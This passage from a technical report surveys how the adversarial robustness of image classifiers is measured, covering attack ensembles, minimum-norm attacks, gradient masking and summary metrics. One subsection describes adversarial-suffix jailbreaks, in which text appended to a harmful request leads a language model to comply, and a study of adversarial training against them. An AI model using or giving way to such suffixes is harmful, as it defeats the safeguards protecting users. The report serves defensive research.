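Robust accuracy doesn't suit this system, since it would count every rejection as a failure. Stutz and colleagues instead count only the images for which the attacker can find a version that passes the threshold, and report the share of these that have a misclassified version that passes. If 95 of 100 images have a version that passes, and 19 of those have a misclassified version that passes, the error is 20%. They gave the ordinary adversarially trained networks the same option to reject.

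| Dataset and ℓ∞ radii | Adversarial training | Confidence-calibrated training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 then 0.4 | 1.7%, then 100.0% | 7.4%, then 11.9% |
| SVHN, 0.03 then 0.06 | 56.0%, then 88.4% | 39.1%, then 53.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.03 then 0.06 | 62.7%, then 93.7% | 68.4%, then 92.4% |

The first radius in each row is the training radius. On MNIST, standard adversarial training fails completely at 0.4, while the calibrated network's error rises by less than 5 points. On SVHN's house numbers, the calibrated network is better at both radii. On CIFAR-10, it brings almost no benefit at the larger radius, where TRADES did better at 81.0% with a much larger network.

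The calibrated network has a lower clean error on CIFAR-10 than adversarial training, at 10.1% without rejection compared with 16.6%. Its drawback is that an attacker may easily be able to make it reject images. This is acceptable when a person can check the rejected images, but not when the system has to act on every image. A low error measured with rejection therefore can't go on the same robustness curve as the other models' accuracies.

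The errors may also be too low, because different attack runs found different failures and more runs would probably find still more. Stutz and colleagues ran seven kinds of attack with 84 restarts in total and kept the worst result for each image. For the calibrated network on SVHN, the best single run gave an error of 23.6%, compared with 39.1% for all runs combined. For the adversarially trained network, a single run gave 52.1%, compared with 56.0% combined.

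### Longer attacks on language models

For language models, the size of an attack can be its length. An adversarial suffix is text that an attacker adds to a harmful request to make the model comply, and longer suffixes tend to work better. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) proves an upper bound on the error of a simplified transformer that learns linear regression from examples in its input. The bound depends on $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$, where $M_{\text{test}}$ and $M_{\text{train}}$ are the numbers of altered examples in testing and training, so doubling the training length keeps this ratio constant for attacks four times as long. In experiments on five open language models with seven or eight billion weights, training on suffixes of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) reduced the success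 of attacks with up to 120 tokens by at least 30%. Attack success rose with the ratio on all five models when training and testing used the same attack, but much less consistently for other attacks, partly because training had reduced the success of two of them almost to zero. The trained models also gave somewhat worse answers to ordinary requests. Protection can therefore extend well past the training length, but a theorem about linear regression only indirectly supports claims about chatbots, and a suffix length isn't comparable to a radius in pixels.

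## Estimating the robustness curve with attacks

Most published results give accuracy at only a few radii, so the shape of the curve between them is unknown. Testers can fill it in by running a fixed-radius attack, which looks for any mistake within a given radius, at many radii. They can instead use a minimum-norm attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that causes a mistake, so one run per image gives the accuracy at every radius.

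### Repeating a fixed-radius attack

PGD is a fixed-radius attack, and so is AutoAttack as a whole, which Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, designed to need no tuning. It combines four attacks:

- APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with the usual cross-entropy loss,
- APGD with a different loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn,
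- FAB, which moves along the decision boundary towards the original image,
- Square, a random search that uses no gradients.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published classifiers. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported in all but two cases, and lower by more than 10% for 13 models.

Running AutoAttack at several radii still leaves gaps between the measured points, and the amount of computation varies. Scionis and colleagues count each forward or backward pass through the network as one query, so a typical gradient step takes two. At the usual ℓ∞ radius, AutoAttack needed 192 queries for a network with no robust accuracy and 6,691 for one with 67.8%. The four attacks run in sequence, and an image misclassified under an early attack presumably skips the rest, so tests at large radii should take fewer queries than tests at small ones.

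Carlini and colleagues suggest a binary search on each image as a more efficient alternative to a grid. If an image's fooling distance is below 32/255, the tester first attacks at 16/255, then at 8/255 or 24/255 depending on the result, and so on. Five attacks narrow the distance to an interval of 1/255. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2020) built their curves this way in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, with 20 attack steps at each radius. The search assumes that an attack that fails at one radius would also fail at every smaller one, which is guaranteed only for a perfect attack.

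### A minimum-norm attack, step by step

Scionis and colleagues' APGD-min, from July 2026, turns APGD into a minimum-norm attack by letting the radius change during the run. The rule for changing it comes from an earlier attack, which Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*. For each image, the procedure is roughly as follows:

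1. Estimate how far away the decision boundary is, and use that as the first radius.
2. Take a gradient step that raises the loss, then project the result back to the current radius.
3. If the altered image fools the network, save the perturbation if it is the smallest so far, and shrink the radius.
4. If it doesn't, enlarge the radius.
5. Repeat, with smaller and smaller changes to the radius.

The first estimate treats the network as if it were linear. Let $m$ be the correct class's score minus the highest wrong score. In Pintor and colleagues' version, the estimated distance is

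$$\varepsilon_1=\frac{m}{\|\nabla_x m\|_q}$$

This is the earlier distance formula for a linear classifier, with an ℓ1 norm in the denominator for an ℓ∞ attack. If $m$ is 2.0 and can fall by at most 0.2 for each 1/255 of perturbation, the first estimate of the radius is 10/255. A real network's scores are not linear in the input, so the attack has to correct this estimate.

Until the attack first succeeds, Pintor and colleagues repeat the linear estimate from the current point. After that, they multiply the radius by $1-\gamma_k$ following a success and by $1+\gamma_k$ following a failure, and never let a shrinking radius exceed the best distance found. The rate $\gamma_k$ falls along a cosine curve from $\gamma_0$ to $\gamma_K$ over $K$ steps:

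$$\gamma_k=\gamma_K+\tfrac{1}{2}(\gamma_0-\gamma_K)\left(1+\cos\frac{k\pi}{K}\right)$$

Here is an invented example for an image whose true fooling distance is 11.1, in units of 1/255. The rate drops much faster than in a real run, to keep the example short.

| Radius | Network fooled? | Best distance so far | Next change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.0 | No | none | new linear estimate, 12.0 |
| 12.0 | Yes | 12.0 | shrink by 10% |
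| 10.8 | No | 12.0 | grow by 8% |
| 11.7 | Yes | 11.7 | shrink by 6% |
| 11.0 | No | 11.7 | grow by 4% |
| 11.4 | Yes | 11.4 | shrink by 2% |
| 11.2 | Yes | 11.2 | stop |

The radius moves back and forth across the boundary, while the recorded distance only falls. A real attack takes one gradient step at each radius, so it may fail only because it took too few steps.

APGD-min chooses its step size as APGD does, but also multiplies it by the same factor as the radius whenever the radius changes. APGD starts with a step of twice the radius, which lets it explore the whole allowed region. At set checkpoints, it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving at the current step size. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the search becomes more local towards the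 end. After a halving, APGD continues from the best point found so far, while APGD-min continues from the best adversarial example.

### Upper and lower bounds

The distance $d_a(x)$ that an attack finds is an upper bound on the true fooling distance $d(x)$, and a certified radius $c(x)$ is a lower bound. For a correctly classified image,

$$c(x)\le d(x)\le d_a(x)$$

The robustness curve counts, for each ε, the images whose distance to the nearest adversarial example exceeds ε. The true curve lies between the certified curve and the attack's curve, because a certificate gives a lower bound on each image's distance and an attack gives an upper bound. If a certificate covers an image up to an ℓ2 radius of 0.24 and the best attack needs a perturbation of size 0.40, we don't know whether a perturbation of size 0.30 could fool the network.

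The lower bound has to come from a proof. CLEVER estimates such a bound, but its estimate can be too large when the network's gradients are misleading, as *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) shows.

A weak attack can make a sharp drop in accuracy look steeper or gentler than it is. Suppose true accuracy is 70% at the training radius and 10% at twice that radius. An attack that misses many vulnerable images at the smaller radius might yield estimates of 90% and 10%, which exaggerate the drop. One that misses many at the larger radius might yield 70% and 50%, which look like graceful degradation. Testers therefore need an attack that works about equally well at every radius.

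### The area under the curve and the Attack Optimality Index

Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, compare attacks by the area under the curves they produce. For attack $a$,

$$A_a=\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\min}}\rho_a(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon_{\min}$ is the smallest radius at which the best available attack reduces accuracy to zero. On the same network, a stronger attack gives a smaller area.

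The area under the robustness curve is the mean fooling distance if the integral covers the whole curve. An image with fooling distance 9 counts as correct at every radius below 9 and as wrong from there on, so it adds 9 to the total before averaging. The ten distances of Model A from the earlier example (0, 3, 6, 9, 9, 10, 10, 11, 12 and 20) add up to 90, so its area is 9.0, in units of 1/255.

The best available attack is a combination. For each image, Cinà and colleagues take the smallest distance that any attack in their collection found. Scionis and colleagues call the resulting curve the attack frontier, and they measure how close attack $a$ comes to it with the Attack Optimality Index:

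$$\mathrm{AOI}(a)=\frac{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_{\min}-A_a}{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_{\min}-A_{*}}$$

Here $A_*$ is the area under the frontier, and $\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_{\min}$ is the area of the rectangle under the curve of an attack that never succeeds. The index is the area an attack removes from this rectangle divided by the area the frontier removes. It is 1 for an attack that matches the frontier on every image and 0 for one that never succeeds.

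Suppose the distances listed for Model A are the frontier, and a weaker attack finds distances of 0, 3, 6, 9, 10, 11, 12, 12, 14 and 25. The integral stops at 20, so the last distance counts as 20 and the weaker attack's area is 9.7. The rectangle's area is 0.9 × 20 = 18 and the frontier's is 9.0, so the weaker attack's index is (18 − 9.7)/(18 − 9.0), or 92%.

The index depends heavily on the hardest image to fool. If that image had a distance of 40 for both attacks, the rectangle would grow to 36 and the index would rise to 97%, even though the weaker attack would do as badly as before on the other nine images. An index of 97% therefore doesn't mean that the distances are within 3% of the best. The index is more useful for comparing attacks on the same network than as an absolute grade, and it doesn't account for perturbations that every attack in the collection missed.

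### Combining attacks under a query budget

Different attacks fail on different images, so Carlini and colleagues recommend taking the worst result across attacks separately for each image. If one attack fools the model on images 1 to 30 out of 100 and another fools it on images 21 to 50, each attack alone leaves an accuracy of 70%, but together they leave 50%.

Combining attacks makes it harder to compare how much computation they use. Cinà and colleagues point out that limiting the number of steps is not enough, since some attacks restart several times or tune their settings within each step. Their software counts every pass through the network and stops the attack when it reaches a set limit.

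Scionis and colleagues divide a fixed budget among several minimum-norm attacks. Their collection includes APGD-min, Pintor's attack and five others, though not every attack works in every norm. Each can also run from random starting points or aim at particular wrong classes, and a single run may use at most 1,000 queries. Trying every possible division of the budget would take too long, so they build the combination greedily:

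1. Start with no attacks.
2. For each attack, calculate how much the average index would rise if the attack received more queries, and divide the gain by the number of added queries.
3. Make the change with the largest gain per query.
4. Repeat until the budget runs out or nothing helps.

If 700 queries for one attack would raise the index by 7 points and 200 for another would raise it by 3, the second is the better choice because it adds 1.5 points per hundred queries instead of 1. A greedy choice can miss a better combination, but it tends to avoid using queries on attacks that add little. With 4,000 queries in ℓ∞, the procedure assigns 3,200 to versions of APGD-min and 800 to Pintor's attack.

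The larger combinations extend the smaller ones, so a tester can begin with 4,000 queries per image and continue to 8,000 or 12,000 if necessary. More queries can lower the curve but never raise it, so if a new model's curve after 4,000 queries is below an older model's curve after 12,000, further attacks on the new model can't reverse the result.

### Results against AutoAttack

Scionis and colleagues chose their combinations using 17 robust models and tested them on 13 others (eight for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet), with 1,000 images per model. AutoAttack doesn't return fooling distances, so they ran it at ten radii and joined the results with straight lines to calculate its index.

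The table gives the results for the 13 held-out models. AutoAttack's averages come from the published scores for each model. The last two columns compare the 12,000-query combination with AutoAttack, first on the whole curve and then at the usual benchmark radius.

| Norm | AutoAttack's mean index | 4,000 queries | 12,000 queries | Models where at least as strong, whole curve | Models where at least as strong, benchmark radius |
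|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 97.8% | 97.8% | 98.9% | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| ℓ2 | 97.1% | 98.8% | 99.6% | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| ℓ∞ | 99.2% | 99.3% | 99.6% | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

The improvement is clearest in ℓ2, where the combination lowers measured accuracy at the benchmark radius by 1.5 points on average. For one ImageNet model, accuracy is 15.5% under the combination, compared with 20.3% under AutoAttack. On a CIFAR-10 model, AutoAttack uses 7,006 queries to reduce accuracy to 71.1%, while the combination reduces it to 70.5% with 4,000 queries and also produces the rest of the curve.

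In ℓ∞, AutoAttack is still slightly stronger at the radius benchmarks use. It finds lower accuracy on eight of the 13 models, and the average difference is 0.2 points. Scionis and colleagues optimised their combination for the whole curve, so a small loss at one radius is not surprising. But most evidence for a cliff comes from ℓ∞, where accuracy at the training radius matters a great deal.

The advantage on the whole curve may be slightly overstated. Joining AutoAttack's points with straight lines probably overestimates the area under its curve somewhat, because a straight line between two points on a curve that is flattening out lies above the curve. The combination was also built to maximise the same index that the comparison uses. Neither problem affects the ℓ2 results at the benchmark radius, which are direct measurements.

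One of the held-out models is MadryLab's CIFAR-10 network trained at 8/255. Its accuracy at that radius was 53.3% under 100 steps of PGD, compared with 51.0% under AutoAttack and 51.5% under the 12,000-query combination. The difference suggests that the PGD figures are a couple of points too high, though part of it may come from using only 1,000 test images.

The combinations contain no gradient-free attack, so Scionis and colleagues warn that they don't faithfully evaluate models with misleading gradients. A sensible approach is to draw the curve with a combination of minimum-norm attacks, run AutoAttack at the training radius and a few larger ones, and keep the smallest successful perturbation for each image.

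### Step sizes and step counts at large radii

An attack tuned for a small radius can fail to reach the edge of a larger one. Ten steps of 1/255 from the original image can change each pixel by at most 10/255, so tests at 16/255 and 32/255 would give the same result as a test at 10/255, and the curve would be flat from there on. MadryLab's tests avoided this problem by scaling the step size to the radius.

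Dong and colleagues also scale the step size with the radius. They use 20 steps of 0.15 times the radius, which total three times the radius. Durgule uses 20 steps of 0.25 times the radius, which total five times the radius. If the step size is fixed, the number of steps has to grow instead. Carlini and colleagues estimate that gradient attacks at a radius of 8/255 usually need up to 100 or 1,000 steps of 1/255, and that this number rises in proportion to the radius.

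To check whether an attack has enough steps, Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling them and seeing whether it fools more images. Durgule instead looked at the loss, which levelled off before the last of the 20 steps at both radii tested.

These checks can catch an attack that stopped too early, but they can miss one that has leveled off at a poor result. Croce and Hein found that PGD with a fixed step size usually stops improving after a few steps, often at a lower loss than APGD reaches. Changing the loss made a bigger difference than changing the step rule. Averaged over 43 models, accuracy under the best version of PGD was 54.8% with cross-entropy and 50.5% with AutoAttack's alternative loss. Under APGD, it was 54.0% and 48.5%. Doubling the steps would not have revealed most of the gap between these results.

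Errors can also come from the attack software. Cinà and colleagues tested 102 versions of 20 attacks and found five programming errors, as well as large differences between versions of the same attack. Many versions return the last image they tried, even if they found a smaller successful perturbation earlier.

### Accuracy that rises or never reaches zero

True robust accuracy can't rise with the radius, so a measured rise means that the attack missed adversarial examples at the larger radius. A tester can repair the curve by counting the model as fooled on an image at 12/255 if any run fooled it on that image at 8/255, but this also removes the rise that revealed the attack's failure. A curve drawn from minimum-norm distances can never rise, however poor the attack, so checking for a rise only works on the separate results of fixed-radius attacks.

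At the other end of the curve, Carlini and colleagues recommend an attack with no limit on the perturbation. Unless the classifier always gives the same answer, this attack should fool it on every image, because it can replace the image with one from another class. Addepalli and colleagues ran this kind of check on their oracle-aligned networks and found that accuracy fell steadily to zero under a seven-step PGD attack. By contrast, *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) reports that PGD could not reduce the accuracy of a published defence, Adversarial Interpolation, to 0% even without a limit, so the attack must have been failing.

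A curve that reaches zero is weaker evidence about the quality of the attack. *Keep It Real* (2025), a study of defences that compress each image before classifying it, argues that if a model consistently fails at larger radii, its robustness at smaller ones is more likely to be genuine. That is reasonable, but a poor attack can also reach zero. If an attack overestimated every fooling distance by a factor of two, its curve would still fall smoothly to zero, but the accuracy measured at 8/255 would be the true accuracy at 4/255.

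### Masked gradients

Masked gradients mislead an attack because they are close to zero, very noisy or point in the wrong direction. They can arise just because a network is very confident. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$\nabla_x L=(p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

where $z_i$ is the score for class $i$, $p_i$ is its probability and $y$ is the correct class. If $p_y$ is almost 1, all the other probabilities are almost 0 and so is every term. Take a network with only two classes whose scores differ by 3. The wrong class has a probability of about 5%, and the gradient is useful. Multiply both scores by 100 and the gap becomes 300, so the probability is about $10^{-130}$, which a computer using ordinary 32-bit numbers rounds to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, although the network gives the same answer as before to every possible image and has the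 same robustness curve.

Croce and Hein found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 model. Nearly all the entries in its gradients were zero, and PGD did little damage. Simply dividing the scores by a constant made the same attack far more effective. Their alternative loss avoids the problem by dividing one difference between scores by another:

$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

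Here $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the correct class scores 5 and the next two score 2 and 1, the loss is −3/4, and multiplying all the scores by 100 doesn't change it.

Other causes of masking need other tests. Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing gradient attacks with several kinds that don't use the network's gradients:

- a gradient-free search such as Square, which should fool fewer images than a gradient attack,
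- adversarial examples made for a similar network, which should also work less often,
- large numbers of random perturbations, which should find no failures that the gradient attack missed.

If an attack with less information about the network outperforms a gradient attack, the gradient attack is probably flawed. The comparison should cover individual images as well as averages, because a gradient attack can succeed more often overall and still fail on many images where a random search succeeds. Gradient-free attacks can also fail on networks that aren't robust, especially those that add randomness to their outputs, so their failure doesn't prove that a network is robust.

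### Networks trained on a one-step attack

One-step training shows how a network can defeat a weak attack without becoming robust. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel by the full radius in a single step:

$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\right)$$

Training on these perturbations is about ten times faster than training with PGD, and it works at first. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021) trained an 18-layer network this way on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*. Around the thirteenth pass through the data, the network's accuracy against FGSM jumped while its accuracy against ten-step PGD collapsed. *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (2021) reports the same pattern after about 30 passes with FGSM and about 180 with a variant, so the timing depends on the setup.

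Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli examined the decision boundary before and after the collapse and found that a new boundary had appeared along the direction of the FGSM perturbation. Small steps in that direction now fooled the network more often than large ones. For example, the network might answer correctly after a step of 2/255, wrongly after steps of 4/255 and 6/255, and correctly again at 8/255. FGSM at 8/255 skips the region where the network fails, but PGD can stop inside it.

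An FGSM test at 8/255 would make this network look very robust. Repeating the test at smaller radii would show accuracy rising as the radius approaches 8/255, which is impossible for true robust accuracy. A binary search using FGSM could miss adversarial examples at 4/255, because after the attack fails at 8/255 the search would try only larger radii. Running PGD at 8/255 would reveal the problem, since an attack with many steps should do at least as well as an attack with one.

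The problem also limits how large a radius one-step training can use. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli cite earlier experiments in which plain FGSM training failed above 6/255 and a version with a random starting point failed above 9/255. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) found that neither version gained from a larger training radius. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli raised the usable training radius from 8/255 to 11/255 by removing the step that projects the perturbation back to the allowed radius. At 8/255, this change also raised accuracy against 50-step PGD with ten restarts from 43.6% to 47.6%. They tested several explanations for the collapse but consider its cause unclear.

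*Fast is better than free* (2020), which introduced the term "catastrophic overfitting", describes a precaution against it that takes little compute. The trainer regularly measures PGD accuracy on a small batch of training images and stops training when that accuracy suddenly drops.

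## Summary numbers and rankings

A leaderboard has to rank models, but when two models' accuracy curves cross, their ranking depends on the radius. Researchers therefore reduce each curve to one number, either by choosing one radius or by averaging over many. Each method loses information, and most don't show whether accuracy falls suddenly or gradually.

### How rankings change with the radius

Risse and colleagues built data by hand to prove that the ranking of two classifiers can reverse between any two disjoint finite sets of radii. Seven images are enough to show the idea.

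In this example, each image is a single number. The first classifier has its boundary at −16 and the second at +16, and both answer A to the left of their boundary and B to the right. Three images of class A lie to the left of −16, at distances 2, 10 and 10 from it. Four images of class B lie to the right of +16, at distances 6, 6, 14 and 14 from it. Both classifiers label all seven correctly. Each image is more than 32 from the farther boundary, so up to radius 16 an attacker can fool only the first classifier on the A images and only the second classifier on the B images.

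| Radius | First classifier, images correct | Second classifier, images correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 8 | 6 | 5 |
| 12 | 4 | 5 |
| 16 | 4 | 3 |

The lead switches between the two curves at every step. The curves depend on separate images, so one can place each curve's drops wherever the lead has to change, for as many radii as needed.

Whether two curves cross can also depend on the norm, even for linear classifiers, because switching norms rescales each classifier's curve by a different factor. Risse and colleagues give two linear classifiers whose curves cross in ℓ2 but not in ℓ∞.

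The theorem shows that reversals are possible, not that they are common. One occurs in Risse and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison, where the adversarially trained network drops from first of four robust networks at 1/255 to last at 8/255. Of 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three large conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 gave results at only one radius, which cannot reveal a reversal.

Larger collections of models show the same instability. Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 models and 10 ImageNet models by accuracy under AutoAttack at ten radii. Across these radii, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places under ℓ2, and all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two places under ℓ∞.

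Many of these ranking changes happen at or below the usual benchmark radius. Under ℓ∞, Scionis and colleagues observed only one pair of models whose order reverses only beyond that radius. This is probably because most models on these leaderboards were trained for the same radius, so their curves have similar shapes. The curves of networks trained at different radii are more likely to cross, as those of the CIFAR-10 networks trained at 8/255 and 16/255 did.

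When two networks' accuracy curves do cross, the gap at a single radius can be large. Under ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10, a network trained against ℓ∞ attacks has 70.3% accuracy at the benchmark radius of 0.5, compared with 58.9% for one trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together. The second network is more accurate at larger radii.

### Median, area and the Defense Optimality Index

With an even number of images, the median fooling distance is the average of the two middle values in the sorted list. In the ten-image example from the start of the report, the middle values are 9 and 10 for Model A and 10 and 13 for Model B, so the medians are 9.5 and 11.5. The area under the curve, which equals the mean distance, is 9.0 for A and 12.4 for B.

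An extreme image can change the area without changing the median. If A's most robust image had a distance of 60 instead of 20, A's area would rise to 13.0 and overtake B's, while its median would stay at 9.5. But the median doesn't reflect how far the other distances lie from it, and it is zero for any model with less than 50% clean accuracy.

The area also includes accuracy at radii where no classifier should have any. A classifier that gives every picture the same label keeps its 10% accuracy up to 255 steps, the largest possible ℓ∞ change, so its area is 25.5 steps, more than twice Model B's. Anyone using the area therefore has to choose the largest radius to include, which is much like choosing a single radius at which to report accuracy.

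Scionis and colleagues' Defense Optimality Index compares a model's area with the best that a pool of models achieves. For each image, they take the largest fooling distance of any model in the pool:

$$d^{*}(x)=\max_{f}\,d_f(x)$$

The curve drawn from these distances is the defence frontier. It describes an imaginary model that is as robust on each image as the best real model for that image. The index is the model's area divided by the frontier's:

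$$\mathrm{DOI}(f)=\frac{\sum_i d_f(x_i)}{\sum_i d^{*}(x_i)}$$

Suppose the ten distances listed for A and B are for the same images in the same order. The larger distance for each image is then 0, 3, 6, 9, 10, 13, 16, 20, 24 and 30. The frontier's area is 13.1, so A scores 9.0/13.1 = 0.69 and B scores 12.4/13.1 = 0.95.

These scores depend on which images each model is robust on. If A's list were reversed, so that A was most robust where B was weakest, the frontier's area would be 16.6 and the scores would fall to 0.54 and 0.75. The scores also depend on which other models are in the pool. Adding a third model that withstands a change of 40 on the last image, but is worse than A and B on all the others, would lower the original scores to 0.64 and 0.88.

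The order of A and B stays the same in all these cases. Every model in a pool has the same denominator, so the index ranks models exactly as the mean fooling distance does. The frontier adds a scale that shows how far a model is from the best result the pool achieves image by image. Scionis and colleagues have released a fixed pool so that researchers can score new models on the same scale. The ranking can change if a stronger attack finds smaller distances, but raising the budget from 4,000 to 12,000 queries left it unchanged in six of eight combinations of dataset and norm.

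On CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, the highest index is 87.7%, for a network from Gowal's group. The same network ranks third under AutoAttack at 8/255, with 66.5% accuracy compared with 67.8% for the two leaders. Because its area is larger, its curve must be above theirs somewhere, most likely past 8/255, so the single ℓ∞ pair that Scionis and colleagues report may be an undercount. In the other three norms, this network ranks between 13th and 16th out of 20, so the ranking still depends on the choice of norm even though the index avoids choosing a radius.

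### Telling a sudden fall from a gradual one

For gradual degradation, a useful summary has to distinguish a curve that stays high and then collapses from one that starts lower and declines steadily. The next two models have ten images each and a training radius of 8:

- Model C: 5, 9, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 11, 12, 13
- Model D: 0, 2, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13, 15, 18, 20

Model C classifies nine images correctly at radius 8 and none at 16. Model D classifies nine correctly at radius 0, six at radius 8 and two at 16. Model E has exactly half of D's accuracy at every radius.

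| Measure | Model C (high, sudden) | Model D (lower, gradual) | Model E (half of D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at radius 8 | 90% | 60% | 30% |
| Median distance | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Area | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Retained fraction | 0% | 33% | 33% |
| Slope ratio | 9.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

C and D have the same median and area, and they have the same Defense Optimality Index whatever other models are in the pool. The area is the same because it adds up the distances at which images fail, regardless of how those distances are spread. Ten images that all fail at 10 give the same total as ten that fail at distances spread evenly from 0 to 20. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge this limit and advise choosing between models based on the part of the curve where robustness matters.

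The retained fraction and the slope ratio distinguish C from D but not D from E. Both are ratios of accuracies or of accuracy differences, so halving the whole curve doesn't change them. Distinguishing all three models requires at least two numbers, one for the curve's level and one for its shape.

All five measures also depend only on the smallest successful perturbation of each image. Olivier and Raj imagine a defence that removes 99% of the successful perturbations around every image. If the smallest one always remained, none of the five measures would change.

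### Averaging certified radii

Researchers who work on randomised smoothing often rank models by the average certified radius. Every correctly classified image contributes its certified radius, and every misclassified image contributes zero:

$$\mathrm{ACR}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}R(x_i)\,\mathbb{I}\left[f(x_i)=y_i\right]$$

The average certified radius is the area under the certified accuracy curve, so it too does not show the curve's shape. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) identifies further problems that come from the smoothing itself.

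They prove that a classifier that always gives the same answer can have an average certified radius as large as one likes. Its noisy copies always vote unanimously, so the only limit on its radius is the number of copies in the sample. They compare such a classifier with one that gets 90% of the votes right on every image, using two equally common classes and noise of standard deviation 1:

| Noisy copies per image | Always the same answer | 90% of votes correct on every image |
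|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking of the two classifiers changes twice as the number of copies increases, even though the classifiers stay the same. Above 200 copies, the constant classifier always ranks as more robust, despite being wrong on half the images while the other is right on all of them. The constant classifier's radius keeps growing with the number of copies, whereas a 90% vote can never certify a radius above 1.28.

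The radius also rises very steeply as the share of correct votes approaches 100%. With the same noise and 100,000 copies, raising an image's share from 99% to 99.9% increases its radius from 2.3 to 3.0. Raising another image's share from 0% to 76% adds the same amount to the total. Improvements that leave the share below 50% add nothing, so a researcher who wants a higher score has little reason to work on difficult images.

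To test whether this matters in practice, Sun and colleagues deliberately designed a training method to exploit it. They trained with random noise as usual, then discarded the hard images partway through, showed the network the easiest ones more often and searched for noise that could still fool it on them. These are the certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 with noise of standard deviation 0.5:

| Training | Average certified radius | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
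|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain noise | 0.562 | 68.7% | 57.6% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
| CAT-RS, the best earlier method by this score | 0.757 | 62.3% | 56.8% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 27.1% |
| Focus on easy images | 0.760 | 59.3% | 54.8% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 29.0% |

The method that ignores hard images has the highest score and the lowest accuracy at radius 0. Its curve is the most gradual of the three, partly because it starts lowest. The earlier methods seem to have shifted in the same direction, though not by design. All those that Sun and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 were less accurate than the plain-noise method at radius 0 and more accurate at large radii.

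The average certified radius has influenced which smoothing models are reported as the best. Sun and colleagues found ten papers at major conferences between 2020 and 2024 that proposed new smoothing models and claimed the best results so far. Seven of them based the claim on the average certified radius, although they improved certified accuracy at only some radii.

Sun and colleagues accept that the gains at large radii are real, and someone who expects large perturbations might prefer the last model in the table. But the average hides the losses that came with those gains. For a fixed number of noisy copies, they suggest reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius across noise levels. This avoids the average, although each point may come from a different model. They also suggest publishing the distribution of vote shares over the test images. If one model has more images above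 every vote share from 50% to 100%, it is better for any number of copies.

### Including the model's confidence

Robust accuracy treats a narrow escape the same as a comfortable one. Guo, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Frontier*, propose the adversarial hypervolume, which also measures how confident the network remains under attack. At each of $N$ evenly spaced radii up to a maximum ε, an attack looks for the change that most reduces the gap $m$ between the correct class's probability and the highest wrong one. The score for an image is the average of these gaps, with zero for any radius at which the attack succeeds:

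$$\mathrm{AH}(x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\max\{0,\ m(x,\,k\varepsilon/N)\}$$

An image with gaps of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 at three radii and a failure at the fourth scores 0.375. If every positive gap counted as 1, the average score over images would equal the mean robust accuracy across the radii.

Guo and colleagues use ten radii, up to the usual benchmark limit, which is 8/255 for ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, so the score doesn't measure what happens past the training radius for a network trained at 8/255. Even with a wider range of radii, the sum would not show the shape of the curve.

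A more basic problem is that a network can be confident without being robust. If a two-class network's scores differ by 1 under the strongest attack, its two class probabilities differ by 0.46. Multiplying both scores by 10 raises that difference to almost 1 without changing any answer.

Guo and colleagues' results include two examples of this mismatch. When they removed the computer-generated images from their training data, accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack at 8/255 fell from 54.7% to 40.8%, but hypervolume rose from 0.46 to 0.56. They attribute this to overconfidence and conclude that both measures are necessary. In their main comparison, a larger network has 72.4% robust accuracy and a hypervolume of 0.43, while their 18-layer network has 54.7% and 0.46. Hypervolume may provide useful information about confidence, but it is a poor way to rank robustness because it can reverse an 18-point gap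 in accuracy.

### Combining radii and kinds of attack

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, compare a model with what adversarial training can achieve at each radius. Their score for an attack, called UAR, adds up the model's accuracy at six perturbation sizes:

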